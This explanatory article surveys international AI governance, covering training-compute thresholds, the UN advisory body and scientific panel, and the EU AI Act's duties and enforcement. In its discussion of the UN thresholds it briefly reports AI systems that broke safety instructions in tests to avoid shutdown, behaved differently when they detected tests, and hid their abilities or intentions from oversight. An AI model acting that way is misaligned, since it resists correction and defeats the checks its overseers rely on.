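# International governance of AI: binding rules, shared monitoring data and the participation of the United States and China

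## What is to be governed, and who writes the reports

International AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and voluntary commitments through which states and companies try to manage artificial intelligence across national borders. Governments held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and several of the bodies that now advise them on AI date from that meeting or later.

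Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that writes code, summarises contracts and plans holidays fits this definition, but software trained only to find tumours in X-rays does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. The difference matters in law because one company may develop a model that many others sell in their own systems.

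Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A law that defines the frontier by a fixed model size will therefore cover ordinary products after a few years unless somebody updates it.

Developers work in a handful of countries, but access to their models is hard to contain within borders, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Users abroad reach a model over the internet. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Even when the weights stay secret, another developer can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers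 of a stronger "teacher". A criminal group can therefore use a model built on one continent to attack a hospital on another, and the hospital's government may have no authority over the developer. Other matters, such as how a school or an employer uses a chatbot, are mostly domestic, and Carnegie expects much of the regulation to happen at home.

### Training compute

Regulators need to identify frontier models, preferably before release, and have settled on training compute as the measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It does not measure the speed of the machines.

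For large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, to pass the token forward through the model, and about four more to work backwards from the model's error and find how each parameter should change.

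Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the level of 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

The same figure can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training reaches half of that. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s would need about twelve weeks to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that declared this model but could show only four weeks of use on those chips would need to explain the discrepancy. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues,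 2025) recommends that regulators require both estimates. The study, written for the Commission's research service, shares a title and an author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing how the model works. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. Most importantly, it roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text. Heim and Koessler call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and conclude that regulators should use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

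The proxy has since weakened. Training has two main stages: pre-training on a very large dataset, and post-training, which refines the model for particular uses. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They already knew that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, a shift they said they probably would not have predicted a year earlier. The Commission's guidelines now count post-training compute too.

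A count of training compute, however, cannot include what happens after training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when their operators allow them more computation per question. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation at the time of use. Two copies of the model in the example, each trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could thus differ a good deal in what they can do. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. And the Commission does not count the compute that went into a teacher model, so a distilled student may inherit abilities that took far more compute to develop than its developer declares. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, though, because it needs a stronger model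 to copy. Training compute is still a fair guide to who is building at the frontier, though a much poorer one to what a particular model can do once people are using it.

### Where the models come from

AI development is highly concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies and other private bodies produced 91% of these models.

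The United States had five times China's computing power but fewer than twice as many notable models, so the hardware figures alone probably exaggerate the gap between the two countries. The hardware figures also leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret, and they show where machines are, which is not always where the company using them has its headquarters.

Other countries do have some leverage. The United Nations panel lists steps in the chip supply chain where one firm has at least 80% of the world market. Two of those firms are outside the United States and China: ASML in Europe, which makes lithography machines, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the most advanced chips.

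Concentration makes governance easier in one respect, because an inspectorate would have few sites to visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal that borrows from nuclear arms control institutions, rests partly on the observation that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. But nearly all of these sites are under US or Chinese jurisdiction, and an agreement that neither government joined would have direct authority over perhaps a tenth of the hardware.

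### Rules and information

Rules for AI are either hard law or soft law. Hard law is legally binding. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules. Soft law consists of declarations, principles, codes and standards that states or companies follow without a legal duty to do so. One example is the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of industrial democracies issued in 2023.

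Carnegie argues that early progress has to rest on soft law, or non-binding agreements, because treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. On many AI questions, it expects governments will not manage this in the short or medium term. But whoever makes a voluntary promise can withdraw it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Soft law can also become binding. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into legal requirements.

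Governments need information about AI development, whatever the rules are. Monitoring means collecting this information and tracking it over time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, does this by maintaining a public database of AI incidents. Monitoring data include compute, test results and incidents, but not the text and images that models learn from.

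Verification means checking that what a state or company reports about its AI development is true. For example, a regulator could compare a developer's declared training compute with the records of the cloud company that rented out the machines. At present governments have more declarations from developers than records to check them against. The United Nations panel observes that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify training compute comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements.

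### Who writes the reports

Governments learn much of what they know about these matters from non-binding reports that experts write to inform or advise them. People who cite "the UN report" or "the international report" often confuse one report with another. Different groups write them, and some groups have more freedom than others to make recommendations.

Scientific assessments, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, gather evidence and avoid recommending policy. The governments at Bletchley asked for that report, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, makes no specific policy recommendations. The forty members of the UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, serve in a personal capacity and similarly describe their work as "policy-relevant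 but not policy-prescriptive". The politics begins as soon as such a report is published. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's findings, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to use them "to act together, and without delay".

The two assessments are also not fully independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both documents describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules and governments that wait for proof may act too late. That account is reasonable, but the agreement between the two documents is weaker support for it than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The pace of AI progress is also a difficulty for annual reports. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete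 doubles every four to seven months, or roughly two or three times between editions. The panel plans to publish shorter thematic briefs in the meantime.

Advisory bodies go further and recommend institutions. The main example is the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whose proposals included the scientific panel. Independent researchers have the most freedom, since they need no government's consent to publish, but they have no mandate and must persuade by argument. Carnegie's paper argues that no single agency could cope and predicts a patchwork of overlapping institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is more ambitious, and suggests that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part in a common scheme of regulation.

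The membership of the *International AI Safety Report*'s Expert Advisory Panel shows how far the major powers support even the most cautious kind of report. In July 2025, the British government's list of panel members covered 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China had nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States had nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The edition published seven months later names the same three organisations and 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Its reasons remain unclear.

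Little can be read into either government's choice. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views, so China's nomination does not commit China to anything. The report no longer had an American nominee, but it still drew on American expertise. Its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers.

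The proposals associated with these reports make three main recommendations. Regions and countries should pass binding laws for the companies that develop the most capable models. Governments should share monitoring data so they can follow AI development beyond their borders. The United States and China should take part because companies in those countries build nearly all the leading models.

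## The UN advisory body's case for shared evidence before binding powers

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted governments to agree on the evidence about AI before giving anyone binding powers over it. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, a regular meeting of governments and several kinds of help for poorer countries. It did not recommend an agency to inspect developers or enforce rules, though it described what such an agency might do and what might make one necessary. Both AI bodies the UN has since created follow from this report.

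### Who wrote the report

Secretary-General Guterres convened the advisory body for twelve months from October 2023. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominees. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI. Other members came from Microsoft, OpenAI and China, including Yi Zeng, a Chinese member who also sits on the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel. All members served in a personal capacity, but some worked for companies that an AI inspectorate would have inspected. The final text was a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

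The members published an interim report in December 2023 and then spent about five months consulting. They held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received more than 250 written submissions and met governments and other groups more than 40 times.

At the advisory body's request, the Secretary-General's technology office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. They worried most about false information (78%), the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%) and inequality (74%). Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. The office invited people through its own networks and those of the advisory body, so the poll is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The results may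 still help explain why the report treats loss of control as a possible reason to create an agency later.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The best-known finding in the report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI is that 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives the body examined. The initiatives, all outside the UN, included the OECD's AI principles of 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. The 118 countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none from the group that contains western Europe and North America.

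The first half of this finding is less striking than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, although the sample leaves out UN agreements and purely regional ones.

The advisory body thought the absence of so many countries was unfair, since AI affects people everywhere, and would make governance ineffective. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and a ban on some kind of AI could be enforced only with worldwide support and monitoring. The argument from fairness is stronger. Nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, so the absence of most others does little to weaken controls on development today. It matters more for controlling how people use AI, learning about incidents abroad and stopping developers from relocating later.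 Countries also do not always stay with an initiative they have joined. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later.

The advisory body found poor coordination inside the UN as well. It listed 27 existing instruments from the UN and related organisations that might apply to AI, such as human rights treaties and trade agreements, and 23 of these were binding. It also listed 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of which was binding.

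### The seven recommendations

The advisory body designed its recommendations to bring in countries left out of existing efforts, connect those efforts and help governments act on their promises.

The first was an international scientific panel. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks appeared. It would mostly assess other people's research.

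The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments would compare their rules and discuss the panel's findings, with companies and civil society taking part. Governments could also use it to voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own authorities. The members did not expect the dialogue to produce worldwide rules for every aspect of AI, an outcome they called "impossible and undesirable".

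The third of the seven proposals was a standards exchange. By the advisory body's count, the main international standards organisations had issued three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, without agreeing on what words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" meant. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of methods for testing AI systems, and identify missing standards, but would not write standards itself. The proposal bears on enforcement because an inspector needs an agreed test. The advisory body noted that formal safety standards could one day give an agency something to verify against.

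The next two recommendations were for a capacity development network and a global fund to help pay for it. The network would link training centres around the world, ideally one or two in each region, and give researchers and officials access to expertise, computing power and data. The advisory body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The fund would pay for smaller things, such as a shared facility for training a model that advises farmers in their own language, rather than try to help poor countries compete at the frontier of AI.

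The sixth recommendation was a global framework for training data, as distinct from monitoring data. It would set common standards for recording where training data come from and offer template contracts for sharing them. The last recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

None of the seven recommendations would give anyone the right to demand information from a developer. Three of them, the network, the fund and the data framework, are mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. These three were probably what many of the 118 countries cared about most, and the advisory body hoped that working on them together would make countries used to cooperating.

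### Why it did not recommend an agency

The advisory body's terms of reference had invited it to give detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. Its first report moved some way in that direction. In the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), the members wrote that self-regulation would not be enough and that new supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure". They set out seven broad functions in order of institutional "hardness", from scientific assessment at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. They then divided these into 15 narrower ones and estimated how long each would take to set up. The last four were the hardest:

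| Function | What it would involve | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm elaboration | Negotiating treaties and other frameworks, binding or not | 24–36 months |
| Enforcement | Settling disputes, assigning liability, and sharing information without exposing commercial or security secrets | 36 months |
| Stabilisation and response | A shared capacity to respond to emergencies, including "off-switches" | 36 months |
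| Monitoring and verification | Checking that AI systems comply with international law | 36 months |

By September 2024 binding powers had moved from the plan to a discussion of what might be needed one day. Some of the organisations consulted had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". But according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's summary of the feedback, governments would first have to accept treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for the harder functions. In paragraph 181 the members reached the same conclusion about an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. They added that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and chose to concentrate on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

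These reasons are not equally good. The point about treaties has some merit, because an inspectorate cannot verify compliance with rules that do not exist. Governments' lack of interest was a fair reason not to spend a year on a proposal they would reject, but it is not evidence that an agency was unnecessary. Another reason was that the case for an agency had not been made, but the advisory body was one of the few groups with a mandate to make that case or show why it failed, and it did neither at any length in its report.

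It does say what might change the answer. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need a stronger institution. Paragraph 207 suggests three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI systems are developing qualities that suggest "superintelligence", which the members said no system had in 2024

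An agency could then set safety standards, monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace or lead to grave human rights violations, and investigate incidents. It could verify that states and companies meet their international obligations and coordinate the response to emergencies. It could also promote peaceful uses of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for atomic energy.

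The members acknowledged the danger in this approach. Because AI moves quickly and is opaque, they wrote, a response that waits for a threat to appear may come too late. They proposed that experts watch for emerging risks. The scientific panel could commission research on whether an agency was needed, and governments would decide. The strategy therefore depends on how well the experts can detect threats and on governments acting promptly on what they report.

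### The older institutions it learned from

The advisory body compared AI with several fields in which governments already cooperate. It asked what each institution in those fields did well and warned against looking for a single one to copy.

The advisory body took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, the idea that countries need a common account of a problem before they can agree on a response. It believed the IPCC's reports had made cooperation easier and pushed UN climate conferences towards concrete decisions. It cautioned, however, that no existing scientific panel was quite suited to AI. One difficulty is that the IPCC's main assessments come out several years apart, while the advisory body wanted some AI digests every quarter. Another, which the report touches on only lightly, is that many facts about frontier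 models are known only to their developers, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without the cooperation of oil companies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. It carries out inspections under agreements with 182 states, backed by possible Security Council action. The advisory body thought the comparison with AI failed because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, largely under state control, while powerful AI is spread across companies and countries. It also expected AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

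That contrast is right about using AI but weaker for frontier training, which takes place at only a few large sites. The advisory body partly acknowledged this in a footnote, noting that the most advanced systems are becoming more expensive even as any given system becomes cheaper, and that the advanced ones are arguably the most important to control. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA might therefore be able to monitor the training of frontier models, but it would have much more trouble tracking copies of them afterwards.

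The advisory body cited civil aviation as an example of enforcement through market access. Experts from industry and government develop safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and countries can keep out aircraft that do not meet them. A plane from New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. But aviation is a mature technology with established regulators in each country, and civil aircraft are easy to tell from military ones. The advisory body pointed out that general-purpose AI has no clear line between civil and military uses.

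The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, works without a treaty. Its members review one another's laws and practices, and countries that fall short suffer damage to their reputations. The advisory body admired the FATF's flexibility but did not mention any specific flaws in the comparison, of which there are at least two. First, the FATF began as the kind of exclusive club that the advisory body criticises elsewhere in its report. Second, a bad review can seriously harm a small country that depends on foreign banks, but it seems less likely to change the policy of the United States or China.

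Even so, the FATF complicates the advisory body's reasoning. If peer review can monitor compliance with financial standards without a treaty, at least some monitoring of AI need not wait for one either. The interim report listed reporting and peer review among its seven functions, one step below compliance, but none of the final recommendations sets up a system of peer review.

### What governments built

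Governments first acted on the recommendations that required the least of them. They had agreed to create a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, and the General Assembly established both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, who serve until February 2029.

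An important difference from the proposal is that the resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters, as the United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026 explains. The panel therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This restriction perhaps made the resolution easier for governments to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports. The interim report had singled out international security as a field where the UN had "unique legitimacy to elaborate norms", and three quarters of the polled experts were worried about AI in armed conflict. The restriction also requires separating civil from military AI, which the advisory body had said was very hard to do.

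In other respects the panel has done much of what the advisory body hoped for. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. It found that most of the effort was at the company level and that few of the instruments included any measure of whether they worked. Some countries had passed AI laws that contradicted one another. Leading developers had begun to hold back models that crossed certain risk thresholds, but they had set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verified them.

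These findings support the advisory body's view that governments lacked a common factual basis. They also expose a weakness in gathering evidence before creating binding powers. The panel reported that AI models can sometimes detect tests and may perform differently as a result, so tests become less reliable as models improve. The panel also cannot require developers to hand over anything. The interim report had called for arrangements with companies for access to information, but the final recommendation on the panel included none. Some of the evidence that could justify monitoring powers may therefore be impossible to collect without them.

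The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives the meeting's purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing "best practices and lessons learned". The programme published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the scientific panel an hour to present its report, followed by two hours for governments and one for a wider group of speakers. The meeting then turned to separate themes, including AI's social and economic effects and the gap between rich and poor countries.

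The official record is a summary by the two chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

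Even on the lower figure, the Dialogue filled much of the gap in representation. If all 163 delegations came from the UN's 193 member states, at least 88 of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives must have been in Geneva. That month, the UN panel was still repeating the claim that 118 countries were not engaged in major AI governance discussions, which was out of date after the Dialogue.

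Attendance is a modest test, however. The chairs' summary records discussions and "emerging areas of convergence" rather than commitments. CADE lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, and cooperation among governments and others. That list does not include the voluntary sharing of serious incidents, one of the four purposes the advisory body had proposed for such a meeting.

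Resolution 79/325 did not create the other five bodies. In July 2026, the United Nations panel still described the global fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General. The needs behind the standards exchange and the capacity network remain. The panel found no comparable standards for evaluating AI across jurisdictions, and reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. Neither the new panel nor the Dialogue has produced the data framework. The Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose remit is wider than AI, partly substitutes for the proposed AI office.

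The interim report allowed six to twelve months for scientific assessment and horizon scanning, but the panel's first report did not appear until 31 months after that estimate. The longest estimates, 36 months for enforcement, emergency response and verification, run out in December 2026, and the UN has set up none of the three for AI.

### Guterres's deadline and the report's own thresholds

When Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the panel's members in February 2026, Minkara quotes him as calling their appointment "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". At a summit in Barbados that November, Guterres went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

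That goes beyond what the advisory body recommended in 2024, and the deadline is tight. Governments took eleven months after its final report to establish a panel and a discussion forum, neither of which has binding powers. The interim report had allowed two to three years for negotiating norms alone. A short framework that set out general duties and left the details for later might be possible by November 2027. Independent oversight with real access to developers would be much harder to achieve.

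Whether the change of emphasis is justified depends partly on the three thresholds in paragraph 207. The first is a low bar because it requires only the *prospect* of uncontrollable or uncontainable systems, and on a plain reading the world has reached it. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that developers lacked reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers set up many such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The panel also warned that existing oversight could not reliably detect a model that was hiding its abilities or intentions.

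It is also badly drafted. Open-weight models were already uncontainable in 2024, in the sense that no developer can recall them. The advisory body must have had something more dangerous in mind, but it did not say what.

The evidence on the second threshold is weaker. The panel warned that AI agents can cause harm with no identifiable person overseeing them, and noted that developers of open-weight models cannot see who is using them or stop misuse. Both facts make it harder to find out who is responsible for a system, but they do not show that anyone has deployed a system that investigators could not trace to an owner.

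The third threshold is the hardest to judge, because the advisory body never defined the qualities that would suggest superintelligence. The panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On one set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, though their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treated these research results as a minimum, since models had improved after the tests. The advisory body's assurance that superintelligence was "not present in today's AI systems" described the systems of 2024, so governments should not rely on it now.

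Meeting one of the three thresholds is enough to reopen the question of whether to create an agency, since the advisory body offered them as separate examples rather than a checklist. Someone would still have to show that an agency could do the job and that the governments of countries with frontier developers would let it. The advisory body suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the matter. So far the panel has named the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments and several sectors as possible subjects for its next briefs, but not the case for an agency.

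## The case for binding rules made by regions and countries

The UN's advisory body set aside the idea of an AI inspectorate partly because there were no binding rules for it to enforce. Regions and countries can write such rules without waiting for the UN. They already have legislatures to pass laws, regulators to apply them and courts to settle disputes, and companies that want to sell in their markets have to comply.

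A statute also applies to companies that would ignore a declaration. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian expert who said that Canada's voluntary code for generative AI carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank report (Appaya and Ng, 2024), lists clarity and enforceability as the strengths of hard law, but warns that it can go out of date quickly and be expensive to implement. The European Union has since had both problems.

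The longer-term hope is that similar statutes will lead to common rules. If two countries use similar definitions, thresholds and reporting forms, a developer can comply with both statutes with little extra work, and the governments can later write the shared parts into a treaty. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before anyone agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. For example, a government with an AI testing institute could give it the power to act on its findings.

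Most legislatures have no frontier AI developer in their territory, so the case for regional and national rules depends on whether they can bind companies based elsewhere. The EU binds such companies by regulating access to its market.

### The EU's duties, step by step

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers must generally document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control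 as examples.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption decides most cases, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

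The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The duty to notify would normally arise before training began, because the developer would already have chosen the number of parameters and training tokens and could calculate the total number of operations from them. For example, the developer of a model that needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations and twelve weeks of training could work out before starting that the model would cross the threshold after about 23 days.

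Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It may do the testing itself because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

A provider must report a serious incident to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, so a provider accused of reporting late can dispute that it was late. It does set graduated deadlines for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

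The last duty is to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack. Without adequate security, the other duties could lose much of their value, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the safeguards the provider added after testing.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

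The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with €10 million in annual sales could in principle be fined more than it earns in a year.

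Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. The UN's scientific panel has no such power. In an implementing regulation, the Commission sets out how it selects independent experts to evaluate models and what procedural safeguards apply before it imposes a fine.

The Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice", rather than fines. In these dialogues, its staff discuss risk assessments with a provider. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. People who work with providers can report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool.

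The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Appaya and Ng warned about this expense. A regulator with too few specialists has to rely heavily on the provider's account of a model, even when it has a legal right to test that account.

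### The code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The Act's duties are broad, and a code of practice published in 2025 spells them out. Its chapter on safety and security covers risks ranging from major accidents to loss of control. It calls for tests of "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a user could already do, and sets staged deadlines for reporting incidents. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it.

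Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can rely on the code to help demonstrate compliance, while other providers must demonstrate it some other way. Signing does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law. That legal benefit comes from following a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

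In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU by a further legal act. The Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Companies that dislike the code's detailed requirements can now stay out of it without risking that the Commission will later extend it to everyone.

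Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the main duties on general-purpose models. The long delays apply to high-risk AI systems. Rules for uses such as hiring move from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products move to August 2028. The EU blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

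Other changes made the law stricter or more centralised. The Omnibus banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems whose providers have failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse of this kind. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider and model developer belong to the same corporate group, so one office can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

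Critics of hard law can point out that the EU set compliance dates before companies had the standards they needed, and had to postpone those dates less than two years after the Act entered into force. Supporters can note that the EU corrected the timetable through its ordinary legislative process and kept the frontier rules in place.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements or national law.

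States that join the convention must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and maintain a framework for assessing and managing risks. It does not create an inspectorate or impose fines on companies.

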